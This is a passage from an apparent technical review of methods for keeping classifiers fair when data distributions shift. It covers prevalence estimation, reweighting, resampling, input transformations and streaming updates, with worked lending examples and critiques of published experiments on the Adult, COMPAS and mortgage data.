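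The first row overstates the method's benefit. The unadapted model had no fairness constraint, so most of its gap does not come from the shift. Its error rates were nearly equal across groups, and by the acceptance-rate formula such a model has a parity gap wherever prevalences differ. With source prevalences of 0.3 and 0.5, the gap would have been about as large on the source data, but the other group would have had the higher acceptance rate. The fall from 0.106 to 0.020 therefore mostly measures the effect of imposing demographic parity on a model trained without it. A fairer test of adaptation would start from a model that satisfied parity on the source data.

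Asiaee and Aryan resampled the Adult census data to produce three shifts, with women and men as the groups. They do not state the unadapted model's accuracy for the third shift.

| Shift | Target prevalences | Parity gap, unadapted | Parity gap, TAP-GPPS | Accuracy, unadapted | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| Moderate | 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
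| Divergent | 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | not given | 0.806 |

Accuracy fell by half a point when the prevalences were close and by 2.5 points when they were 0.25 apart, as expected, because equal acceptance rates force more errors on groups that differ more. The convergent shift also confirms that drift was not the main cause of the parity gaps without adaptation. If the model's error rates had been equal across groups, a difference of 0.05 in prevalence could have produced a parity gap of at most 0.05, so the other 0.10 or more came from unequal error rates.

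### Why the correction adds so little

On the synthetic data, the full method's gap was only 0.003 smaller than the gap with new cut-offs alone. Single runs varied by about 0.015, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

We should expect no difference, because the correction multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor and so keeps them in the same order. If the lender has decided to accept the 40% of group B with the highest scores, it accepts the same people before and after the correction, and only the cut-off changes. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.50 on the old scores accepts the same applicants as a cut-off of 0.37 on the corrected scores.

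The lender also doesn't need to know prevalence to equalize acceptance rates, because it can score the new applicants and count how many in each group pass. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) adjusts a model's fairness on an unlabelled public dataset, which is possible because measuring demographic parity requires no true labels. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) applies the same idea to models that predict a quantity instead of a class, and proves that the remaining unfairness shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of unlabelled records.

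This argument holds only if the cut-offs come from target data. Asiaee and Aryan chose cut-offs on a validation set, but they do not say, in the main text or appendix, whether the comparison method's validation records came from the source or the target. Their result suggests the target. At the accuracy they report, TPR − FPR must be about 0.6. If the cut-offs had equalized acceptance rates on the source data, swapping the prevalences would have raised one group's rate by about 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and lowered the other's by the same amount. The gap would have been about 0.24, ten times the 0.023 they measured.

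Sampling error can explain the remaining gap. If a lender sets cut-offs that accept exactly 40% of 500 records in each group, the acceptance rates among all applicants will still differ by about 0.025 on average. In Asiaee and Aryan's tests, the parity gap fell below 0.05 with roughly 500 target records per group. A lender that receives 50 applications a month from its smallest group would need ten months to collect 500, and prevalence could change again by then.

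### Uses of the prevalence estimate

The prevalence estimate can help the lender choose the common acceptance rate by showing which cut-off makes fewer errors, which counting acceptances would not reveal. Suppose the lender can use either a lenient cut-off for group B, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, or a strict one, with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.08. At the old prevalence of 0.30, the lenient cut-off makes slightly fewer errors, 20.0% compared with 20.6%. At a prevalence of 0.20, the strict cut-off makes clearly fewer errors, 16.4% compared with 20.0%.

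In the synthetic experiment, the correction did not have even this advantage, and accuracy was the same with and without it. The two groups had swapped prevalences, so if they were equal in size, overall prevalence did not change and the best acceptance rate probably changed little. A recession that lowered prevalence in both groups would test the correction better.

The correction matters more when a decision depends on the probability itself. A lender that sets interest rates by risk, or lends to anyone more likely than not to repay, needs the corrected probabilities. After the factory closure, a group B applicant with an old score of 0.63 has an even chance of repaying. Saerens and colleagues measured the benefit in a setting without a fairness constraint. When the true prevalence was 10%, correcting the probabilities with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they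 reached with the true prevalence.

The forecasts of fairness gaps described earlier also use the estimated prevalence. However, Asiaee and Aryan warn that without target labels, predictive parity is much harder to restore than demographic parity.

### Acceptance rates in proportion to prevalence

One fairness criterion cannot do without the estimate, because prevalence is part of its definition. Biswas and Mukherjee (2019), in *Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality*, start from a US guideline under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of another's. If the true prevalences are 0.6 and 0.8, their ratio is 0.75, and a classifier that made no mistakes would break the rule. They propose instead that the ratio of acceptance rates should match the ratio of prevalences:

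|π(A)/π(B) − acceptance rate of A/acceptance rate of B| ≤ ε.

In the original lending example, the ratio of prevalences is 0.60/0.30 = 2 and the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.56/0.38 = 1.47, a gap of 0.53. After the factory closure, the ratios are 3 and 1.75, and the gap is 1.25. The criterion therefore conflicts with demographic parity whenever prevalences differ. It also depends on the recorded labels being unbiased, since a group would receive fewer loans if the records understated its creditworthiness.

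Matching the ratio alone is not enough, because a lender could satisfy the criterion by accepting 6% of group A and 3% of group B. In *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020), they therefore add a second measure, the difference between each group's acceptance rate and its prevalence. Their method, CAPE, tries to make this difference small:

1. For each group, resample the training records to prevalences of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and train a classifier on each of the ten samples.
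2. Estimate the group's prevalence in the unlabelled target data.
3. Use the classifier whose acceptance rate on the target data is closest to the estimate.

The ten prevalences are 0.1 apart, so the chosen classifier's acceptance rate can differ from the true prevalence by up to 0.05, plus any error in the prevalence estimate and in how closely the classifier meets its intended rate. In theory, training on a resampled group has the same effect as correcting the original model's probabilities by Bayes' rule, so CAPE and TAP-GPPS are more similar than they appear. They differ mainly in their goals, since CAPE matches acceptance to prevalence and TAP-GPPS equalizes acceptance across groups.

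Biswas and Mukherjee trained CAPE on COMPAS records from 2013 and tested it on records from 2014. The recorded prevalence of reoffending rose from 0.327 to 0.636 among white defendants and from 0.486 to 0.706 among black defendants. CAPE estimated the 2014 values as 0.592 and 0.644, respectively.

| Result on 2014 records | CAPE | No constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, white / black | 0.640 / 0.694 | 0.552 / 0.684 |
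| Predicted to reoffend, white / black | 0.612 / 0.623 | 0.284 / 0.542 |
| Gap in proportional equality | 0.082 | 0.376 |
| False positive rate, white / black | 0.461 / 0.380 | 0.132 / 0.259 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 0.027 | 0.289 |

CAPE was more accurate for both groups and much closer to proportional equality. But it also flagged far more people who did not reoffend, and among white defendants this false positive rate rose from 13% to 46%. The apparent rise in reoffending that might have made this acceptable was probably an error in the data.

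Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the news organization ProPublica had made a mistake when it compiled its widely used two-year file. For defendants screened after 1 April 2014, the file includes 998 who reoffended and none who did not. Biswas and Mukherjee used 6,087 records for the two races, which suggests that they worked from this file. If the 998 are spread across races like the other records, removing them would lower prevalence in the 2014 test data from about 0.68 to about 0.4, close to the 0.42 of 2013. The shift in prevalence that CAPE adapted to may therefore have come almost entirely from ProPublica's mistake.

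A second test used a survey of US medical spending from 2015 and 2016, in which prevalence hardly changed. CAPE again came closer to proportional equality than the unconstrained classifier, with a gap of 0.135 compared with 0.483, but drift cannot explain this improvement. The unconstrained classifier predicted heavy use of medical care for only 3.7% of white people and 1.4% of others, when the true shares were 25.3% and 11.7%, and CAPE corrected this imbalance. Asiaee and Aryan describe similar tests on both datasets but report no results for them.

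### When the assumption fails

In the Adult experiments, Asiaee and Aryan resampled records within each combination of sex and income label, so the method's assumption held by design. The results therefore do not show how much worse the method would perform if that assumption failed.

The error can be large. In the earlier income example, a covariate shift raised the group's true prevalence from 0.41 to 0.53 and its acceptance rate from 0.50 to 0.70. BBSE would attribute the whole rise in acceptance to prevalence, which it would estimate at 0.87. An estimate above 1 would have revealed the mistake, but 0.87 is plausible. The corrected probabilities and predicted error rate would be wrong, and a lender using them might approve far too many loans.

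*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) applied BBSE to models classifying medical images from a different scanner, in 18 scenarios with different class proportions. The correction lowered macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average. The new scanner had changed the images themselves, so the prevalence estimates were unreliable. The study did not compare demographic groups.

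TAP-GPPS would still equalize acceptance rates, and so restore demographic parity, if the assumption about the shift failed. It counts acceptances directly on target records, and the correction preserves the ranking within each group even when the estimated prevalence is wrong. A wrong estimate can lead the lender to choose a poor common acceptance rate, but each group will still have that rate, apart from sampling error.

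Both TAP-GPPS and CAPE require each person's group membership, first to estimate prevalence and then to apply the right cut-off or classifier. Asiaee and Aryan leave the case of restricted access to this information to future work.

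## Reweighting and transforming data to match the new population

A lender can equalize acceptance rates by counting how many new applicants pass, but it can't count true positives until it knows who has repaid, so equal opportunity and equalized odds require more information. Several methods use a sample from the target population to change either the classifier's training data or the records it scores. Taturyan and colleagues say one drawback of earlier work is that it requires knowing the deployment distribution at training time. Their own method uses a range of group shares instead.

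### Weighting old records by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, people with the same file repay as often as before. Old records can then stand in for new ones if the lender gives each record a weight, called the density ratio:

weight(x) = P(x in target) / P(x in source).

In the earlier income example, the weights for low, middle and high earners are 0.6, 1 and 2, which give the three bands their target shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. At repayment rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, repayers make up 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.53 of the weighted group. The lender approves only middle and high earners, and the repayers among them make up 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.47 of the group. The true positive rate is therefore 0.47/0.53 = 0.89. This is the correct rate for the target population, and the calculation uses no target labels.

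The lender can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to predict which dataset a record came from. If the two datasets are equal in size and the second classifier predicts a 2/3 chance that a high earner's record came from the target, the odds are 2 to 1 and the weight is 2.

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) proves that reweighting can solve the fair-training problem exactly under two assumptions. The first is that the chance of an error for given inputs stays the same, which the paper ensures by using only a suitable subset of the inputs. The second is that the fairness constraint has the same value in source and target, so only the prediction error needs weights. The income example breaks the second assumption because the group's true positive rate rises from 0.76 to 0.89. A lender facing such a change would have to reweight the fairness constraint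 too.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when source and target barely overlap, because a few source records then carry most of the weight. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, point out that reweighting's error with a finite sample is bounded only if the average weight over the target is finite. They mistakenly give two bell curves with equal spread and slightly different means as a case where this condition fails. The average there is finite and equals exp(d²), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations. For bell curves, it becomes infinite only if the target's variance is at least twice the source's.

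Reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the average is finite. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 5,000 source records are equivalent to about 1,800 target records when the source and target means are one standard deviation apart, and to about 90 when they are two apart.

### A game against the worst plausible labels

Rezaei and colleagues avoid large weights by treating training as a game between a predictor and an adversary. The predictor gives each target applicant a probability of repaying. The adversary then assigns label probabilities to the same applicants to maximize the predictor's error, but its labels must reproduce certain averages in the source data, such as the average of income multiplied by the repayment label.

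Without a fairness requirement, the best strategy for the predictor is

P(repays given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(x) × θ·x)), where r(x) = P(x in source) / P(x in target).

This is logistic regression with an extra factor, r, the inverse of the density ratio. If an applicant's file gives θ·x = 2 and such files are equally common in both populations, r is 1 and the probability is 0.88. If such files are ten times as common in the target, r is 0.1 and the probability is 0.55. Ordinary reweighting would give the few old records of this kind large weights, whereas the game makes the predictor less certain about such files.

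To enforce equal opportunity, Rezaei and colleagues add a penalty for the gap in true positive rates among target applicants. The real labels are unknown, so they use the adversary's. If q is the adversary's probability that an applicant repays and p is the predictor's, then

estimated true positive rate = Σ (q × p) / Σ q,

with both sums over the target applicants in one group. For three applicants with q of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and p of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.99/1.6 = 0.62. Training repeats with different penalty weights until the estimated gap between the groups is zero. Equalized odds needs a second penalty for false positives. Demographic parity needs no guessed labels at all, so the method can impose it directly on the target inputs.

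The lender must have unlabelled target files that record group membership, and it must know each applicant's group when it decides. The size of the correction depends on r. If nothing has changed, r is 1 everywhere and the method reduces to fair logistic regression. As the populations become more different, r approaches 0 for more of the new files and the correction grows.

At r = 0, the file drops out of the formula. Within each group, all applicants whose files have no counterpart in the source data then get the same probability. That probability is one half unless there is a fairness penalty, in which case group membership determines it. This is a cautious response to missing evidence, but a lender would struggle to justify refusing an applicant on that basis. Rezaei and colleagues kept r at or below 10 in their experiments. On three small datasets, they also kept it above a floor of 0.01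 or 0.1, so every file had some influence.

They tested the method on four datasets: COMPAS, German credit records, a survey of drug use and records of heart arrhythmia. The smallest had 452 people and the largest 6,167. To create a covariate shift, they found the main pattern of variation in the inputs and sampled the source and target data from different parts of it. They ran ten trials at each of three shift strengths and compared the method with six others, including fair logistic regression with density-ratio weights.

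The method had the smallest equal-opportunity gap in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and shift. The exception was the drug data with almost no shift, where separate cut-offs chosen on source data gave a smaller gap. The smaller gap often came with a slightly higher error rate. On COMPAS, the best penalty weight was close to zero at the larger shifts, which means that the shift itself had improved fairness and there was little left for the penalty to correct.

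These tests favor the method in two ways. Selection depended only on the inputs, so the covariate-shift assumption held by design. Rezaei and colleagues also created the shift along the first of the two main patterns in the inputs, then estimated the densities from those same two patterns. A lender facing a real shift wouldn't know in advance which pattern to examine.

### Working from a few unlabelled records

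Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) got very different results when they ran Rezaei and colleagues' method as a baseline in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*. They had labelled source data but only a small unlabelled sample from the target, and they measured equalized odds. They report that the method was "consistently worse across the board", including on the drug and arrhythmia data that both papers used. They attribute this to the method having to estimate two densities explicitly, which is very hard with few records and many inputs.

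Their own method starts from an upper bound on the target error. Let L(x) be the model's average loss on people with file x. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in both populations, so

target loss − source loss = average over target of (1 − r(x)) × L(x).

Because 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the right-hand side is at most the average of e^(−r) × L(x). The last step replaces L(x), which depends on unknown labels, with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. That gives

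target loss ≤ source loss + ε × average over target of e^(−r(x)) × entropy(x).

Training lowers both terms on the right. The factor e^(−r) is 1 for a file never seen in the source, 0.37 for one equally common in both populations and 0.05 for one three times as common in the source. Training therefore pushes the model hardest to be confident about files that are rarest in the source relative to the target. A small network learns r during training, with its values constrained to average 1 over the target, as the true ratio does.

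This is almost the reverse of the game, which makes the model uncertain about unfamiliar files. Greater confidence helps if the model already favors the correct outcome, but entrenches the mistake if it doesn't. The constant ε reflects this risk, because it must be at least as large as the true probability of any outcome divided by the model's probability for it. If the model gives a 1% chance to something that happens half the time, ε is at least 50 and the bound is useless. Havaldar and colleagues therefore train on the source data alone before adding the entropy term.

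For fairness, they compress each file into a short internal representation and train the model to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' representations in the target. This needs group membership but no labels. However, a classifier built on perfectly matched representations satisfies demographic parity, and a useful classifier can't also satisfy equalized odds when prevalence differs between groups. Matching the representations too closely therefore works against equalized odds, the criterion they measure.

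On the Adult, arrhythmia, drug and community crime datasets, their method achieved better trade-offs between error and equalized-odds gap than the alternatives. On Adult, it reached an error of about 15% with a gap of about 0.075. Two standard density-ratio methods, with the same fairness term added, gave results that varied far more between runs. On the drug data, the variance of these two methods' error was up to 20 to 40 times as high.

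Havaldar and colleagues also study shifts that affect only one group, such as in advertising, where large companies dominate the training data and small advertisers look quite different once the model is in use. Matching representations can backfire under such a shift. Suppose group B's loan applicants change and group A's do not. Matching the groups in the target places B's new applicants among A's, where the only labelled examples come from A, so the classifier's predictions for B are based on A's repayment history. With the entropy term added, the equalized-odds gap on the Adult and arrhythmia data was as little as half that of other methods at a similar error. On the crime data, an ordinary neural network did about as well.

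In *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, Stan and Rostami also update a fair model using only unlabelled new records. Their algorithm adjusts the model to keep its internal representation unbiased as the inputs change. They tested it on three common fairness datasets.

### When the link between label and group changes

Covariate-shift methods assume that the old labels remain a reliable guide. A different problem arises when the share of positives rises in one group relative to the other. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, measure this link by the ordinary correlation ρ between label and group. For two groups A and B,

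ρ = c × √(P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(Y = 1) × P(Y = 0)), where c = π(A) − π(B).

A correlation shift is any change in ρ. In the original lending example, the prevalences of 0.60 and 0.30 give c = 0.30 and ρ = 0.30. After the factory closure, the prevalences are 0.60 and 0.20, and both c and ρ rise to about 0.40.

Enforcing a fairness constraint on old data does not ensure fairness after such a change. Suppose a classifier satisfies demographic parity when c is 0.30 and separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, with TPR − FPR = 0.6. If c then falls to 0.15, the acceptance-rate formula gives a parity gap of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. A stricter limit during training would not have prevented this, because the gap on the old data was already zero.

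The old constraint can also reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Parity requires the two groups' error rates to total at least c, so a classifier trained on the old data has a total of at least 0.30, though 0.15 might be enough in the new population. In a simulation by Roh and colleagues, the best classifiers for highly correlated data were no longer the best when the correlation fell.

They also derive a limit for a classifier that must keep its gaps in both demographic parity and equalized odds below ε:

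|c| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε.

When TPR − FPR = 0.6, ε must be at least 0.09 if c = 0.30 and at least 0.045 if c = 0.15. A limit of 0.05 on both criteria would therefore be impossible to meet in the old population but might be possible in the new one.

### Resampling before fair training

Roh and colleagues adjust the training data to the new correlation and then run an existing fair-training algorithm on the result:

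1. Collect the labels and group memberships of some target records, and use them to estimate a range for c.
2. Find new shares for the four combinations of label and group. The shares must bring c into the range while changing the old ones as little as possible. Overall prevalence and group proportions may each move only by a set amount, 0.1 in the experiments.
3. Draw a new training set from the old records, giving each record a weight equal to its combination's new share divided by its old share.
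4. Train on the new set with any algorithm that limits unfairness during training.

Step 3 doesn't change the files within each combination, so the new training set can match the target exactly only under prevalence and demographic shift. Step 2 matches only the difference in prevalence between the groups. For the factory closure, the smallest adjustment that raises c from 0.30 to 0.40 gives prevalences of about 0.65 and 0.25 instead of the target's 0.60 and 0.20. This mismatch matters little for demographic parity if the classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, but it could matter more for predictive parity.

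The correction grows with the estimated change in c, but the method makes only the smallest adjustment that the range from step 1 allows. If the range includes the old value, the method makes no adjustment. If the range is 0.35 to 0.45, it adjusts c only to 0.35. A lender with few new labels will therefore correct too little, which is a safe error. Roh and colleagues saw this in tests with deliberately wide ranges, where the results fell back to those of the fair-training algorithm alone.

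A wrong estimate can do more harm. When the true correlation was 60% of the old one, resampling improved fairness only if the estimated correlation was above 30% of the old one.

Roh and colleagues measured unfairness as the largest difference between one group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. On synthetic data whose correlation had fallen by half, resampling cut this measure from 0.048 to 0.003 for FairBatch, a training algorithm that changes how often each group appears in the batches it learns from. Removing the correlation from the training data was less effective, giving 0.055, probably because the target data still had half of the correlation.

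A harder test used real drift, with training on the Adult census data from the 1990s and testing on American Community Survey data from the 2010s, in which the inputs had also changed. The estimate of c from 1,000 new records was 0.140, and the true value was 0.147. Its standard error is about 0.03, so the estimate was this close partly by luck. The table gives accuracy followed by the demographic parity measure.

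| Fair-training algorithm | On the old data | On the resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Constraints | 0.646 / 0.104 | 0.665 / 0.079 |
| Adversarial training | 0.637 / 0.137 | 0.638 / 0.051 |
| FairBatch | 0.643 / 0.128 | 0.694 / 0.068 |

FairBatch trained directly on the new population reached 0.704 and 0.044. Resampling therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy and about 70% of the lost fairness, even though the inputs had changed in ways the method does not model.

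The main obstacle in lending is getting labels, because the 1,000 records need no inputs but must show who repaid. A lender that can't wait for repayment outcomes could estimate each group's prevalence from unlabelled applications, as Asiaee and Aryan do, if their assumption of a prevalence shift holds.

### The comparison with Shifty

Roh and colleagues also compared resampling with Shifty, the fixed-level method that tests candidate classifiers against stated proportions. They gave Shifty the exact test distribution and their own method the exact value of c, so neither method had to estimate these inputs. Both used FairBatch for training, and the correlation in the test data was half that in the training data. Each cell gives accuracy followed by unfairness, averaged over five runs. In columns that combine both criteria, unfairness is the larger of the demographic parity and equalized-odds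 measures.

| Method | Synthetic, parity | Synthetic, both criteria | COMPAS, parity | COMPAS, both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBatch alone | 0.821 / 0.048 | 0.849 / 0.091 | 0.647 / 0.038 | 0.650 / 0.187 |
| With Shifty | 0.838 / 0.024 | 0.844 / 0.063 | 0.647 / 0.029 | 0.649 / 0.162 |
| With resampling | 0.836 / 0.003 | 0.852 / 0.058 | 0.648 / 0.027 | 0.657 / 0.130 |

Both methods were fairer than FairBatch alone in every column, and resampling was the fairest. The advantage over Shifty was large only for demographic parity on the synthetic data. On COMPAS, it was 0.002 for demographic parity and 0.032 for both criteria together, with standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.014 across runs.

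Roh and colleagues explain that Shifty chooses among models already trained on the old data, while resampling trains a new model on data that resemble the new population. If none of Shifty's candidates suits that population, choosing the best one has limited benefit. This explanation fits the version of Shifty they tested better than the original, in which Giguere and colleagues penalize candidates during training if they look unfair under the new proportions.

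The figures also don't reflect Shifty's guarantee, which resampling does not offer. A lender could use both methods by training on resampled data and then applying Shifty's test to separate records.

Later work studies changes in correlation and inputs together. *Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (2024) combines a model that transforms inputs between settings with one that learns a fair representation. One of its tests uses images of digits rotated by six angles and colored red or green, with color as the sensitive attribute. The correlation between color and label ranges from 0 to 0.8 depending on the angle. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) is a benchmark of face images from four visual domains with 14 labelled attributes. The correlations between sensitive attributes and labels differ substantially across the domains, so a method that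 adjusts only for image style would leave part of the shift uncorrected.

### Transforming files before a frozen classifier

Reweighting and resampling both require the lender to retrain its classifier, which may be slow or, if it bought the model from a supplier, impossible. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, leave the classifier as it is and change the files that it receives. Each group has its own transformation, T, and the classifier f scores T(x) instead of x. Training chooses the transformations that minimize

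λ × prediction error + (1 − λ) × W(scores of group A, scores of group B),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. If the distance is zero, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and demographic parity holds at every cut-off. A lender that later raised its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 would not upset it. For equal opportunity, the distance compares only the scores of repayers, and equalized odds adds a second distance for defaulters.

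Each transformation is a normalizing flow, a neural network made of reversible steps, so the original file can always be recovered and no information is lost. The frozen classifier may still make poorer use of the new file. The classifier must provide both its predictions and how its error would change with small changes to the input. Many commercial systems would not provide the second, although Huang and colleagues call the classifier a black box.

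When the data change, the lender retrains AdapFair's transformations on inputs, labels and group membership from the new records. The two terms of the objective determine how far the transformations move the files, and AdapFair does not estimate the size of the drift. The method saves computing time, but because training uses labels, the lender must still wait for repayment records. If the lender can't use group membership when it makes decisions, it can train a single transformation for everyone, but it still needs group membership during training.

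In a first test on artificial data, AdapFair had an accuracy of 0.887 and a parity gap of 0.084 before the shift, and 0.891 and 0.076 after it. A post-processing method's accuracy fell to 0.613 and its gap was exactly zero, about what a classifier would achieve by refusing everyone. However, the shift was unusually easy to undo. It moved the center of every group and class by 10 units along both inputs, so subtracting 10 from each input would have reversed most of it.

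For the health test, Huang and colleagues used records from a US insurer, training a classifier on men's records and then the transformations on women's. The classifier predicted whether a patient would be free of the illnesses counted by the Charlson index, a standard measure of serious disease, and the sensitive attribute was age, above or below 60. AdapFair performed almost as well with the classifier trained on men as with one trained on women. An earlier flow-based method, fitted to the women's records with the same frozen classifier, varied widely in accuracy and fairness.

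The income test used Michigan as the source and Alabama as the target, with women and men as the groups. The researchers compared AdapFair with post-processing and methods that learn fair representations. They conclude from their experiments as a whole that AdapFair preserved the classifier's performance better than the alternatives.

Prevalence hardly changed in either of these tests.

| Positive labels in training data | Source | Target |
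|---|---|---|
| Health, over 60 / under 60 | 49.7% / 81.4% | 51.4% / 83.0% |
| Income, women / men | 24.4% / 42.4% | 20.4% / 40.1% |

The difference in prevalence between groups changed by 0.1 percentage points in the health data and 1.7 in the income data. For a classifier with TPR − FPR = 0.6 in both groups, a shift of this size would change the parity gap by at most about 0.01. The inputs may have changed more, but the prevalence shift would have had little effect on the fairness of a method fixed on the source data. Neither test shows how AdapFair would perform under a shift like the factory closure.

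Huang and colleagues also applied the method to a large image model that classifies skin lesions, this time to meet a new fairness requirement rather than to handle a shift. The parity gap between lighter and darker skin fell from 0.171 to 0.047, and accuracy barely changed. The gap between age groups fell from 0.310 to 0.035, but accuracy dropped by about 9 points. Prevalence differed by 19 percentage points between skin tones and by 51 between age groups, which explains why accuracy fell more in the second case.

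### "Drift" as a difference between groups

*Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift* (Yang and Meliou, 2023) uses "drift" to mean differences between groups' data within a single dataset. A model trained mostly on the majority group fits the minority badly, much as an old model fits new data badly. The paper's two methods, DifFair and ConFair, address this problem rather than a shift to a new population.

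DifFair trains a separate model for each group and scores each new person with the model whose training data that person most resembles, without using their group membership. ConFair trains a single model but gives more weight to records that are typical of their group and label, so that outliers in a small group do not distort it. Yang and Meliou split each of their seven datasets at random into training, validation and deployment data, so all three follow the same distribution. Their results therefore give no evidence about fairness when the population changes over time.

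## Updating a classifier as data arrive

Most of the methods so far adapt a classifier once, from one source population to one target. A lender that receives applications every week faces a long series of targets, which researchers call a data stream, and may have to update its classifier many times. Any update can reopen a fairness gap that an earlier one closed.

### Correcting each chunk before learning from it

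In *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019) divide the stream into chunks of 1,000 records. The classifier predicts each chunk's labels, and the true labels arrive shortly afterwards. The method then compares the acceptance rates of the two groups. If the favored group's rate is higher by more than a threshold ε, the method corrects the chunk before the classifier learns from it.

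One form of correction, called massaging, changes some of the labels. The number of labels to change in each group is

M = (accepted in A × size of B − accepted in B × size of A) / size of chunk.

Suppose a chunk contains 500 people from each group, and the classifier accepts 280 from group A and 190 from group B. Then M = (280 × 500 − 190 × 500)/1,000 = 45. Massaging relabels 45 refused members of group B as positive and 45 accepted members of group A as negative, so that each group has 235 positives. A second model, trained on the same chunk, picks the people closest to the decision boundary.

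The other form of correction, reweighting, leaves the labels unchanged. It gives accepted members of group A a weight of 235/280 = 0.84 and accepted members of group B a weight of 235/190 = 1.24. Both corrections grow with the measured fairness gap, regardless of the size of the drift that caused it. In the experiments, massaging worked better than reweighting.

Iosifidis and colleagues compared accumulating classifiers, which keep what they learned from earlier chunks, with resetting classifiers, which discard it whenever the gap exceeds the threshold and start again from the corrected chunk. Each kind had one version that learned from every chunk and another that learned only from corrected chunks.

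Iosifidis and colleagues argue that learning only from corrected chunks slows adaptation to drift, because the classifier never trains on chunks that pass the fairness check. They did not measure how quickly any version adapted. Resetting took less computing time than accumulating, but accumulating generally left less discrimination, probably because a resetting classifier loses too much of what it learned and has to relearn patterns that return.

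The first test used the Adult census data, in which the share of high earners is 19 percentage points larger among men than among women. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each new person by the ten most similar people in the previous chunk, best balanced accuracy and fairness. Massaging cut its acceptance gap from 19% to 4% and lowered its accuracy by almost one point. It keeps only one chunk, so the advantage of accumulating does not apply to it.

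The second test used 200,000 artificial records with 20 sudden drifts and a level of discrimination that varied between 0% and 30%. Accumulating classifiers again discriminated less than resetting ones. A Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as records arrive, lost accuracy between chunks 77 and 90, when four drifts came close together.

The census test provides little evidence about drift, because Iosifidis and colleagues fed the records to the classifier in file order rather than chronological order, and the gap in the data stayed between 15% and 25%. The fall from 19% to 4% therefore mostly measures the effect of imposing demographic parity on biased data.

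They also set ε to zero, so the method corrected almost every census chunk, and the versions that learned only from corrected chunks skipped almost none. With this threshold, even a perfectly fair classifier would trigger a correction in about half of all chunks by chance. The method would not correct a classifier that began to favor women, because the measured difference would then be negative.

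### Adding experts as the stream grows

Resetting discards everything the classifier knows, even if only one kind of applicant has changed. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2023), in *FEAMOE*, combine several small models, called experts, so that one can change while the others stay much the same. A further model, the gating network, decides how much weight each expert gets for a given file:

prediction(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) × predictionᵢ(x),

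where gᵢ(x) is the weight on expert i and the weights add up to 1. If self-employed applicants start to behave differently, a new expert can take over their files while the older experts continue to handle employees.

The method trains its first expert on k records to minimize prediction error alone. After every k more records, it adds an expert and raises the weights on the fairness penalties. In the Adult experiment, k was 4,000 and the weights rose by 0.02 each time. The method adds experts on this fixed schedule whether or not accuracy or fairness has drifted, although Sharma and colleagues present it as a response to such drift. If the data kept arriving forever, the number of experts and the weights on fairness would both grow without limit.

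There are three penalties, and a developer can use any of them:

- For demographic parity, the penalty is 1 − p for each member of the disadvantaged group and p for each member of the other group, where p is the predicted probability of a positive label.
- For equalized odds, the published formula gives a penalty of 1 − p for each true positive case and p for each true negative case, in both groups.
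- For "burden", the penalty is the difference between the groups in how far refused applicants are, on average, from the decision boundary.

The first penalty keeps raising one group's predictions and lowering the other's after the gap has closed, so a steadily increasing weight could reverse the discrimination. The second treats both groups alike, so it is an ordinary penalty for errors and can narrow the gap only by making the classifier more accurate. On the Adult data, the burden penalty alone also improved the other two fairness measures, with reasonable accuracy.

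The main test of drift used US mortgage applications from 2007 to 2017, with women and men as the groups. For each year, Sharma and colleagues trained a separate neural network on 100,000 applications, then tested all the networks on applications from 2016 and 2017. In general, networks trained on older data were less accurate and had larger fairness gaps. Training on a sample of the same size drawn evenly from all previous years did not help.

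They then updated two kinds of model with one pass through the newer data. FEAMOE stayed more accurate than neural networks with fairness constraints and had smaller gaps on every fairness measure, however old the original training data. The paper shows these results only in plots, without exact numbers, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The comparison with networks that received no updates is harder to interpret, because those networks also had no fairness constraints.

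The label in the mortgage data records whether the applicant received a mortgage, not whether they repaid it. A small gap in true positive rates therefore means the model reproduces past approvals about equally well for women and men. If lenders treated women unfairly in 2016, the updated model would learn to do the same.

### Retraining only after harmful drift

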